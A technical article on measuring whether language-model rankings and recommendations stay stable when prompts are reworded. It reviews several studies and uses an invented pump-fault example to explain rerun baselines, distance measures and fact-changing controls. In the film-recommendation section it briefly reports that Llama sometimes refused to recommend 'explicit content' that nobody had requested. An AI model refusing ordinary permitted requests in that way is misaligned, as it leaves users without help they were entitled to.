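| Edits | About five rewordings of each of about 20 shopping questions | One rewording of the instructions | 127 combinations of grammar changes and 6 kinds of typing error for each of 200 requests |
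| Models | gpt-5.4-mini, claude-sonnet-4-6 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 3B, DeepSeek LLM 7B |
| Runs | About 6,000 with rewording and 6,000 reruns | 63,000 comparisons per wording | 26,600 edited requests per model |
| Measure | Jaccard similarity | Spearman's rho and significance tests | Average rating, popularity, genre and mature content |
| Rerun control | 30 runs of each of 50 questions, measured separately | None with the same wording and settings | Ten runs of each original request |

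### Recommended brands

Jack and colleagues' questions covered business software, professional services and consumer products, and both models could search the web. Two other models read each answer, and a brand counted only if both readers labelled it as recommended. The researchers then computed Jaccard similarity for pairs of answers, ignoring the order of the brands. The last column below converts each average into the approximate number of shared brands if both answers named five:

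| Pair of answers | Average Jaccard similarity | Shared brands out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, same model and settings | 0.50 to 0.61 | 3.3 to 3.8 |
| Same question, different model | 0.33 | 2.5 |
| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 | 2.2 |
| Different region, language or level of detail | 0.135 | 1.2 |

The cosmetic figure is the one that bears on invariance, because the last row covers requests that differ in substance. (The paper also classes a change from "CRM" to "AI CRM" as constraint-adding, but its 0.135 seems to leave such changes out.)

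The 95% interval for cosmetic rewording runs from 0.215 to 0.361. Its upper end is well below the lowest rerun average, so the rewording probably had a real effect. Jack and colleagues also say that rewording a question changed the brands more than switching to another company's model did. The evidence for that is weak, because the interval includes 0.33, the value for switching models.

Some of the drop may come from edits such as "recommend a CRM", which asks for one product instead of several. An answer that names one product can't have a Jaccard similarity above 0.20 with an answer that names five. The paper combines these edits with synonym swaps, such as "top" for "best"; a separate figure for the swaps would be a cleaner test. With about one edit of each kind per question, the cosmetic result is based on roughly 40 rewordings and 2,400 of the 6,000 runs.

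### Whether the brand study's figures are comparable

The researchers calculated the rerun and rewording figures in basically the same way, by averaging the similarity over pairs of single runs. The number of runs doesn't bias this average, so it doesn't matter that they ran each question 30 times for one figure and 20 times for the other. They left claude-sonnet-4-6 at high reasoning effort out of the rewording test, but this hardly affects the comparison, since the average rerun similarity is 0.56 over all four combinations of model and effort and 0.55 over the three used in both tests.

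The choice of questions matters more. The reruns used 50 questions, and the rewordings started from about 20. If those 20 covered markets with more competing brands, their answers would overlap less even without any rewording. The researchers could check this without new runs, because they ran each reworded question 20 times per setting, which gives 190 pairs of reruns for each wording per setting.

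More reasoning didn't make the recommendations noticeably more stable. Between low and high effort, similarity between reruns rose from 0.50 to 0.54 for gpt-5.4-mini and fell from 0.61 to 0.59 for Claude. For reworded questions, more effort changed the similarity by at most 0.05, according to the paper, but only gpt-5.4-mini ran at both levels in that test.

Another set of figures in the paper looks inconsistent. The average similarity between low-effort and high-effort runs of the same question was 0.59 for gpt-5.4-mini and 0.64 for Claude. Jaccard similarity can serve as a kernel for maximum mean discrepancy, whose square can't be negative, so the average similarity between two settings can't exceed the average of the similarities within them, apart from sampling error. Those within-setting averages are 0.52 for gpt-5.4-mini and 0.60 for Claude. With 30 runs of each of 50 questions, chance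 is an unlikely explanation, so the researchers may have paired or selected these runs differently. The main gap between reruns and rewordings is much larger than this inconsistency, but it should be recomputed from the raw answers.

### The part played by web search

Jack and colleagues think that a small change in wording leads to different search results, and so to different brands for the model to choose from. This is plausible, but their figures don't test it directly. They report how much the retrieved websites overlapped between reruns (from 0.40 for gpt-5.4-mini at low effort to 0.74 for Claude at high effort), but not how much they overlapped when the question was reworded. The websites Claude retrieved overlapped more at high effort than at low effort (0.74 against 0.63), yet its recommendations overlapped slightly less.

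The study therefore measures a whole product, including live search, and can't show how sensitive the model alone is to wording. This may be the right measurement for a shopper, but an engineer who wants to improve the assistant would need to repeat the test with saved pages.

The readers that extracted the brands also add noise. When both read the same answer, the similarity between their lists of recommended brands averaged only 0.65 to 0.67. Counting only brands that both readers found removes some errors, but a brand can still drop out because one reader missed it. This noise affects both reruns and rewordings, so it can't easily explain the gap between them, though it may lower both figures.

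All four authors work for Unusual, a company in the field. They conclude that tools which track a brand with a few fixed prompts are unreliable, and that the industry needs a different unit of measurement. They may have a commercial interest in that conclusion. All the runs took place on a single day, so the study doesn't compare the effect of wording with the changes over weeks that users of those tools want to see.

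### Rankings of countries

Trhlik and colleagues asked a model to choose between two countries on one of six questions, rather than to produce a complete ranking. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two were factual (which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy). The model either simply answered or made its choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. It could reason for up to 768 tokens first.

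Fifteen countries make 105 pairs. With six questions, five tasks and 20 repeats, that gives 63,000 comparisons. The researchers gave the model each comparison with the countries in both orders. A country gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat, and the researchers ranked the countries by their totals.

The main study varied the task across five models, but the rewording test used only Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and one alternative wording. The alternative changed the line that set the task, for example from "writing" to "composing" a Reddit post, and the line that asked for a decision. This was a mild edit because the six questions and the country names stayed the same.

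Rewording had much less effect than changing the task:

| | Rewording | Change of task |
|---|---|---|
| Country ranks that shifted significantly | 40 of 450 (8.9%) | 320 of 900 (35.6%) |
| On matters of taste | 11.7% | 45.0% |
| On factual questions | 3.3% | 16.7% |

The researchers also compared the rankings from the two wordings for each question and task. Spearman's rho averaged 0.985 and never fell below 0.946. Countries moved by an average of 0.36 places, and the largest move was four places, on the question of which country has cooler people.

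The 8.9% is a clearer failure of invariance than the 35.6%. A video script and a school essay have different audiences, so someone might reasonably pick a different country for each when the question is about vibes, but not when it is about life expectancy.

Some of the effect of rewording seems to have been real in the study by Trhlik and colleagues, although they describe it as incidental noise. They didn't rerun the original wording at the same settings. In the closest test to a rerun, they kept the wording and lowered the temperature from 1.0 to values between 0.2 and 0.8. The new rankings correlated with the originals at an average rho of 0.992 or 0.993, and countries moved by about 0.2 places. Across the 90 combinations of country and question, lowering the temperature produced at most two significant shifts, whereas rewording shifted 31 combinations in at least one task. This comparison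 is rough because the two counts may group the tasks differently.

A second test, on the individual choices, found less, flagging 3 of 30 combinations of question and task after rewording. If rewording had no effect, the test would still flag three or more about one time in five. However, the test is poor at detecting scattered changes in a ranking, because it measures a shift in a common direction across all 105 country pairs, and changes in opposite directions can cancel.

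### How combining many answers makes a ranking stable

In the pump example, the ranking can stay the same even though single answers vary a lot. Suppose the engineer asks about each pair of causes separately, 20 times per pair, and ranks the causes by total wins. Suppose also that the model picks each cause with the probability implied by the two reports' counts, such as 0.8 and 0.7 for A above B.

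Both reports would then give ABC about 98% of the time. But single answers about A and B would differ between the reports 38% of the time, and single complete rankings 66% of the time. The edit changed the probabilities, but the model still favoured the same item in every pair, and 20 repeats are usually enough to identify that item.

The country rankings combine even more answers. Each country faces 14 opponents, so a change that helps it against one and hurts it against another leaves its total the same. Large gaps between countries also keep the rankings stable. If one country wins nearly every comparison and another loses nearly every one, a modest change in probabilities won't bring them close together.

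The individual choices behind these rankings were much less stable. When Trhlik and colleagues swapped the order of the two countries, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct picked the same country only 81.6% of the time. The swap doesn't change the meaning of the question, though some of the choices would also have changed if the same prompt had been rerun. The researchers count a comparison as a draw when the model's choice changes with the order, which keeps a preference for the first or second option from affecting the ranking. This is sensible for estimating a model's overall preferences, but a person who asks only once gets an answer that may depend on the order.

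Spearman's rho is also insensitive to small changes in long lists. In a ranking of 15 countries, swapping two consecutive entries lowers it by only 0.004, so an average of 0.985 corresponds to about four such swaps. In another part of the study, five models ranked 50 outcomes, such as receiving money or saving animals, under the five tasks. Rho between tasks averaged 0.96, but on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

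The result shows only that, for one model and one mild edit, the order of 15 countries averaged over many comparisons changed little. The researchers didn't test rewording on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that reacted most to a change of task.

### Film recommendations

In a master's thesis, Lacalamita had three models recommend ten films for each of 200 requests. All the requests came from one template, which began with a name and a mood and had gaps filled with phrases such as "a film that is raw". The models were small or old (the GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024), and he set the temperature to zero.

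He applied every combination of seven grammar changes based on patterns in real dialects, such as dropping "is" or replacing "don't want any" with "ain't want no". He also applied six kinds of typing error, one at a time. The mildest doubled or swapped letters in 15% of the words. The heaviest shuffled the inner letters of every word of four letters or more, which turned "friends in the evening" into "fdierns in the enienvg".

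The outcomes were features of the recommended films, such as their average IMDb rating and how many people had rated them. None of them depends on the order of the list. These measures would also stay the same if an edit replaced all ten films with others that were equally popular and highly rated.

Grammar changes moved the average rating by at most 0.03 points on a ten-point scale. Only one of the 21 combinations of grammar change and model showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. Grammar changes affected popularity more. With Llama, each of the seven changes raised the typical number of votes by 12% to 19%, and with GPT-4o-mini, three of them raised it by 3% to 5%. With DeepSeek, none had a significant effect.

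Typing errors had larger effects, especially on Llama. Adding or removing spaces raised the average rating of its films by 0.63 points, made their typical number of votes about five times as high, and raised the share of action films by 16 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini, the same edit raised the number of votes by 16% but didn't significantly change the average rating. Every significant shift in popularity, for any model, was towards better-known films.

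It's doubtful that the heaviest typing errors preserve the meaning of the input. A patient person can recover the words, but a small model may not be able to. One of Llama's answers mentioned a possible language barrier or typo, then offered two interpretations of the request. Recommending famous films is a reasonable response when a model can't decipher the request. The grammar changes are a fairer test of invariance.

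Lacalamita measured the variation between reruns carefully, but his comparison of it with the effects of grammar can mislead. For a single request, the average rating had a typical standard deviation of 0.024 to 0.039 between reruns. He describes the effects of grammar as no larger than this noise, but they are averages over about 200 requests, which reduces random noise roughly 14-fold. An effect smaller than the variation for one request can therefore still be real, as the popularity results for GPT-4o-mini suggest.

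The models sometimes failed to return a usable list of ten films. DeepSeek failed on 13% of the original requests. Llama failed on none of the original requests but on 5.9% of those with typing errors, sometimes because it refused to recommend "explicit content" that nobody had asked for. Lacalamita reports these rates but leaves the failed answers out of the other comparisons, so the shifts in rating and popularity don't reflect these failures, which users would notice.

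### Why the numbers don't fit on one scale

In the pump counts, the apparent effect of rewording depends heavily on the measure used. Jaccard similarity between complete answers and Spearman's rho between the two combined rankings both equal 1, which suggests no effect. But the total variation distance is 0.20, and when runs are paired across the two reports, 66% of the pairs disagree.

Even when the prompt was unchanged, Jaccard similarity between runs was 0.90 to 0.95 for films and 0.50 to 0.61 for brands. The film models ran at temperature zero without web search and had to give exactly ten titles. The brand models searched the web and could name any number of products, and two other models then had to agree on what each answer recommended. SparkToro's volunteers almost never got the same list of brands twice, but those lists could still have had a similarity of 0.5 or more, because a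 single different brand prevents an exact match.

The share of significant shifts is even harder to compare because it depends on the number of repeats. The 8.9% for countries came from 20 repeats per wording. With 200 repeats, the test would detect smaller shifts, so the percentage would probably rise even for the same model. An average Jaccard similarity would stay about the same with more runs.

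Several differences between the tasks probably add to the contrast. A question about the best CRM has many defensible answers, and a slight change in probabilities can bring in a new brand, whereas the set of 15 countries is fixed. Web search can return different facts after a small change in wording, while the models in the country and film studies used only what they had learned in training. The brand study also compares single answers, whereas the country study compares totals. No one has varied these factors one at a time in a common test across the three tasks, so how much each contributes is unknown.

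None of the three studies computes total variation distance between distributions of full rankings, and Priest's study of consumer complaints used it only for tiers of remedy. The three studies also leave out some of the uses where order matters most, such as ranking search results, job candidates or possible diagnoses. Results for brands and countries are a poor guide to how stable those rankings would be.

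The pump assistant has only one feature in common with each study. Its list of causes is fixed, like the list of countries, but its user acts on a single answer, as a shopper does. If future studies published the ranking from every run along with the exact prompts, other researchers could compute whichever measure suited their use. Trhlik and colleagues have partly done this by releasing more than 1.2 million of their models' individual choices.

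## Checking that a stable ranking still responds to the facts

An assistant that answers ABC to every report would pass any test that only rewords the report, even though it would give the same ranking for a different fault. To rule this out, the engineer needs a fact-changing control, which is an edit that alters a relevant fact and should change the ranking.

A model can return the same ranking every time because it copies the order in which the prompt lists the causes. Reordering the list would reveal this. A model can also ignore the report and rank the causes by how common they are in pumps generally. Its ranking would then stay the same even if the report were reworded and the list reordered, and only changing the facts in the report would reveal the problem.

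### An edit that should promote B

The original pump report contains little evidence for B, the blocked inlet filter. The engineer can add one sentence:

> The pressure drop across the inlet filter rose from 0.1 bar to 0.6 bar.

A clogged filter resists the flow, so this reading is direct evidence for B. The increase of 0.5 bar also matches the fall in outlet pressure. The hot bearing still supports A, so B needn't come first every time. Before the first run, the engineer writes down a prediction that B will come first more often than it did with the original report.

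According to *JevOut* (2026), the CheckList method of 2020 already separated invariance tests from directional tests, in which the output should change in a known way.

Suppose twenty runs with the extra sentence give BAC 13 times, ABC 4 times and BCA 3 times, and the second batch of original runs gives ABC 10 times, ACB 6 times and BAC 4 times. (These counts are invented, like the others.) B came first in 4 runs of the first original batch. The other batches compare with it as follows:

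| Batch | TV from the first original batch | Runs with B first | TV if the model always answers ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second original batch | 0.10 | 4 of 20 | 0 |
| Reworded report | 0.20 | 6 of 20 | 0 |
| Report with the filter reading | 0.60 | 16 of 20 | 0 |

If the filter reading had no effect, a difference as large as 4 against 16 would occur less than once in 2,000 tests. The last column shows that the control is necessary, because a model that always answers ABC gets the best possible score for rewording.

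The table gives the count for B as well as the TV distance because an edit that wrongly promoted the motor fault could also produce a distance of 0.60.

The control should also promote an item that isn't already at the top. If the edit had strengthened the evidence for A, a model that always answers ABC would have put the right cause first. A second control could promote C, because a model that uses the filter reading may still ignore evidence about the motor.

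The new sentence also mentions the filter, and a model might rank B higher just because "filter" appears more often. The engineer can check this by adding "The pressure drop across the inlet filter stayed at 0.1 bar" instead. This sentence uses nearly the same words but is evidence against B, so B should come first less often than with the original report.

### Style and facts in consumer complaints

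Priest measured responses to wording and to facts in the same three systems. His study is a single-author preprint, and its outcomes are ordered remedy tiers rather than free rankings. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles and judged their own rewrites, and Jev judged both sets. Priest registered his main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints he had held back.

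The TV between the two models' paraphrases hardly depended on the age, education or social position they imitated. It averaged 0.091 when both models imitated the same type of writer and 0.092 when they imitated different types. Within a complaint, about 47% of the variation in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy came from which model wrote the paraphrase, which is further evidence that the choice of paraphrasing model matters.

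Complaints written in the styles of older, college-educated or higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies. But in the held-back complaints, the rate of monetary remedies differed between groups by at most 0.5 percentage points.

Decisions on individual complaints varied more than the small group gaps suggest, because changes in opposite directions cancel in a group average. Two style versions of the same complaint received different monetary decisions 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. GPT-5-mini, the least stable of the three, gave at least one different decision among the 36 versions for 22.9% of complaints.

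For the fact-changing control, Priest had GPT-4o-mini edit 200 complaints. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. The tiers run from 0 (no action) to 2 (monetary remedy):

| System | Effect of stronger facts, in tiers | Effect of weaker facts, in tiers | Total effect divided by the largest style gap | Style pairs with different monetary decisions |
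|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.17 | −0.41 | 49 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.89 | −0.39 | 387 | 6.3% |
| Jev | +0.76 | −0.30 | 75 | 2.6% to 3.3% |

All three systems responded far more to facts than to style, so their small style gaps don't come from ignoring the text. But the ratios exaggerate the contrast. GPT-5-mini has the highest ratio, even though it responded less to the facts than GPT-4o-mini did and its answers differed most often across styles. Its ratio is so high because the divisor, its largest average style gap, was only about 0.003 tiers.

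A fairer comparison uses the average absolute difference between two style versions of the same complaint, because opposite changes then don't cancel. In a set of 500 complaints, this difference was 0.147 tiers for GPT-4o-mini and 0.084 for Jev. The total effects of the fact edits, 1.58 and 1.06 tiers, are about 11 and 13 times as large. Cancellation would also distort the ratio for the pump. B's average position is 2.0 in both the original and the reworded runs, and 1.2 with the filter reading, so the measured effect of rewording is zero and the ratio would be infinite. It's better to report both effects than their ratio.

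The fact edits were also an easy test, because a documented bank error is very clear evidence. The complaints with weaker facts also sounded less confident and less coherent, so the edits didn't change only the facts. A third edit, which multiplied every dollar amount by ten, raised the rate or probability of a monetary remedy by only 4 to 12 percentage points. A control works best when people agree beforehand on what should happen. Here it's hard to say whether the increase is too small, because a larger loss doesn't make the bank more at fault.

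Changed facts could also explain some of the instability between styles. Priest's two model auditors flagged 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites, but they agreed on which to flag barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.16, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When he dropped every rewrite that either auditor had flagged or whose dollar amounts differed, GPT-4o-mini's rate of conflicting monetary decisions fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%. So changed facts don't seem to be the main cause, although this check covered just 40 complaints and no person verified the auditors' work.

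### Whether consistent answers are more often correct

If a model gives opposite rankings for two wordings of the same facts, at least one ranking is wrong, even if nobody knows the correct one. Matching rankings don't prove that the model is right, because it may have made the same mistake twice. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) likewise says that invariance testing can reveal when irrelevant features are driving an answer but can't establish that the answer is correct.

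Some researchers nevertheless test whether consistency under paraphrase can serve as a proxy for competence, which would be useful in philosophy and other fields that have no answer key. A colleague of Caspar Oesterheld posted one such experiment on the forum LessWrong, which Oesterheld calls small and preliminary. Language models scored critiques on conceptual subjects. Oesterheld approved 398 slightly reworded critiques by hand and collected 20 to 40 scores for each wording. He then compared each model's inconsistency with how often it ordered pairs of critiques wrongly.

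For one pair of wordings, he estimated the squared difference between the judge's true average scores as

(x̄ − ȳ)² − (s²ₓ + s²ᵧ)/n,

where x̄ and ȳ are the observed averages, s²ₓ and s²ᵧ are the sample variances, and n is the number of scores for each wording. The subtraction removes the upward bias that random variation would otherwise add. He combined these estimates and divided by the variance of the judge's scores over the whole dataset.

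Like the fact-changing control, that division helps keep a judge from looking very consistent just because it gives every critique nearly the same score. Suppose rewording shifts the average scores of two judges by 0.05. If the first judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 across different critiques, its inconsistency is 0.04. If the second judge's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.05, its inconsistency is 1. The correction isn't perfect, as Oesterheld notes, because a judge can increase its variance just by giving more extreme scores.

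Less consistent judges tended to make more errors, but the relationship was weak:

| Judges compared | Correlation between inconsistency and error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 models with the same prompt | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 Nano with 116 combinations of prompt and temperature | 0.24 | 0.0095 |
| Claude Haiku 3 with 105 such combinations | 0.027 | 0.78 |

The first figure excludes one extremely inconsistent model. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, but the rank correlation hardly changes. Oesterheld considers the GPT-5 Nano test more important because it bears on whether making a given model more consistent would also make it more competent. A correlation of 0.24 means that consistency accounts for about 6% of the variation in error. Noise in both measurements probably lowers that figure, but for now consistency is a poor way to choose between prompts.

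In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) also found that more accurate models were usually more stable. They gave six models 150 medical exam questions. MedGemma, the most accurate at 87%, kept its answer after 90% of paraphrases. OpenBioLLM, the least accurate at 55%, kept its answer after 49%.

They also ran a kind of fact-changing control, in which each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer and the researchers removed these from the question one at a time. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time. It changed less often when the model had answered the question consistently across repeated runs (rank correlation −0.466). Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut.

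The result has other possible explanations. Removing one of several findings that point to the same diagnosis shouldn't always change the answer. The test also has no baseline from rerunning the unchanged question, so it can't separate the effect of a removal from random variation between runs. OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer in 73% of repeated runs on average, so two runs of the same question would differ at least 27% of the time, and removing a concept changed its answer 28% of the time. If both tests used the same temperature, the removals may have had no effect on that model. Random variation explains less of the result for MedGemma, which gave its most common answer in 96% of repeated runs but changed its answer after 23% of the removals, though it would still contribute to the negative correlation.

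A more consistent model can be less correct. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a certain property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. The models whose judgments more often matched what they had produced were also more likely to repeat clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This kind of consistency is different from stability under paraphrase, and ten models are too few to establish a general rule.

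A model can answer consistently even when a question has no single correct answer. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Eleven of the 12 models they tested gave the same recommendation in all ten runs for at least half of the dilemmas. The 25 physicians they surveyed were much more divided. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. The models' recommendations did respond to substantive changes in the values at stake, but a patient who asked a model several times could easily conclude that the choice was clear. A pump assistant that always answered ABC when A and B were almost equally likely would mislead the fitter in the same way.

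### Averaging over orders or wordings

An engineer who finds the assistant's rankings unstable may try combining several of them. *Found in the Middle* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called *permutation self-consistency*, which repeatedly shuffles the items in the prompt, collects a ranking for each shuffled list, and returns the Kemeny consensus, the ranking closest to all of them overall. With twenty shuffles, GPT-4's average correlation with the correct order of ten arithmetic expressions rose from 0.835 to 0.896, and GPT-3.5's rose from 0.640 to 0.752.

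They also prove that the consensus approaches the true ranking as the number of shuffles grows. The proof assumes that every answer puts some randomly chosen items in the correct order and places the rest at random. A systematic error breaks this assumption. If the assistant underrates filter faults wherever B appears in the list, the consensus will underrate them too.

*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to newer models. Its system, PCFJudge, has a model compare four candidate answers in seven orders, then combines the scores and rankings to pick the most factually reliable one. On 300 items, accuracy rose from 86.00% to 91.33% for GPT-5.4 (p = 0.0025) and from 86.33% to 89.67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (p = 0.064), so the evidence is stronger for GPT-5.4.

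These figures average three complete rounds of seven orders, so each item took 21 calls instead of the ordinary method's one. A single round gave 89.33% for GPT-5.4 and 88.00% for Claude. As a control, the researchers showed each model the original order seven times and combined the answers, which gave 86.00% and 86.67%. A single round of shuffling therefore helped more than repetition, by ten items out of 300 for GPT-5.4 and four for Claude.

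Combining answers helps most when their errors are independent. If each order puts the best candidate first 70% of the time, the majority of seven independent answers is wrong about 13% of the time. If all seven always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, which is no better than one answer. Huang and colleagues point out that the errors are probably correlated, because every call uses the same model and the same candidates.

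A system that combines a model's answers is different from the model itself, so its stability is weak evidence of how stable the ranking is for a user who asks once. Testing the combined system requires treating each complete round as one run. With seven orders per round and twenty runs per batch, each version of the pump report needs 140 calls.

The engineer also has to repeat the fact-changing control on the combined system, because voting can hide the model's response to evidence as well as its response to wording. Suppose a new fact raises B's chance of coming first from 20% to 40%, and A comes first the rest of the time. A majority vote over enough answers will still put A first almost every time.

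Averaging over wordings has similar limits. Priest rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and averaged the decisions. The average difference between versions fell by 18% for GPT-4o-mini, partly because any average of three decisions varies less than a single decision. A majority vote over the three styles lowered the rate of conflicting monetary decisions only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The averaged system still kept 96% of its response to the fact edits.

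Another approach is to restrict how the model processes the items so that their order has almost no effect on a single answer, as InvariRank does (*One Pass, Any Order*, 2026). This avoids repeated calls, but it doesn't stop a reworded report from changing the ranking. Accuracy still needs a separate test. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that different measures of consistency usually agreed with each other but could diverge from the quality of the recommendations.

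### What to report

A reader can judge a claim of invariance only if the report gives enough detail to check it. The last column shows how the entries could look for the pump:

| Item | What to state | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | How many there are, where they came from, and which facts matter to the ranking | One invented failure with three causes |
| Edits and their audit | The exact texts, who wrote them, their edit distances, who checked them and how many failed | One rewording, checked against the list of facts |
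| Model and settings | Exact version, dates, temperature, system prompt, seeds, and any search or memory | The same version and settings as the working assistant |
| Runs | Number per batch, the order in which they ran, and every failed answer | 20 in each of four batches, interleaved, with no failures |
| Level of ranking compared | Full ranking, first item, top few or one pair | Full ranking |
| Distance | The measure and its value | TV = 0.20 |
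| Rerun baseline | The same measure between two unedited batches | TV = 0.10 |
| Interval | The range of true values that the data allow, and the method used | True TV of at most 0.59, with 95% confidence |
| Margin | The largest acceptable change, chosen in advance | 0.10, so the result is inconclusive |
| Fact-changing control | The changed fact, the predicted direction and the response | Higher pressure drop across the filter; B first in 16 runs instead of 4; TV = 0.60 |
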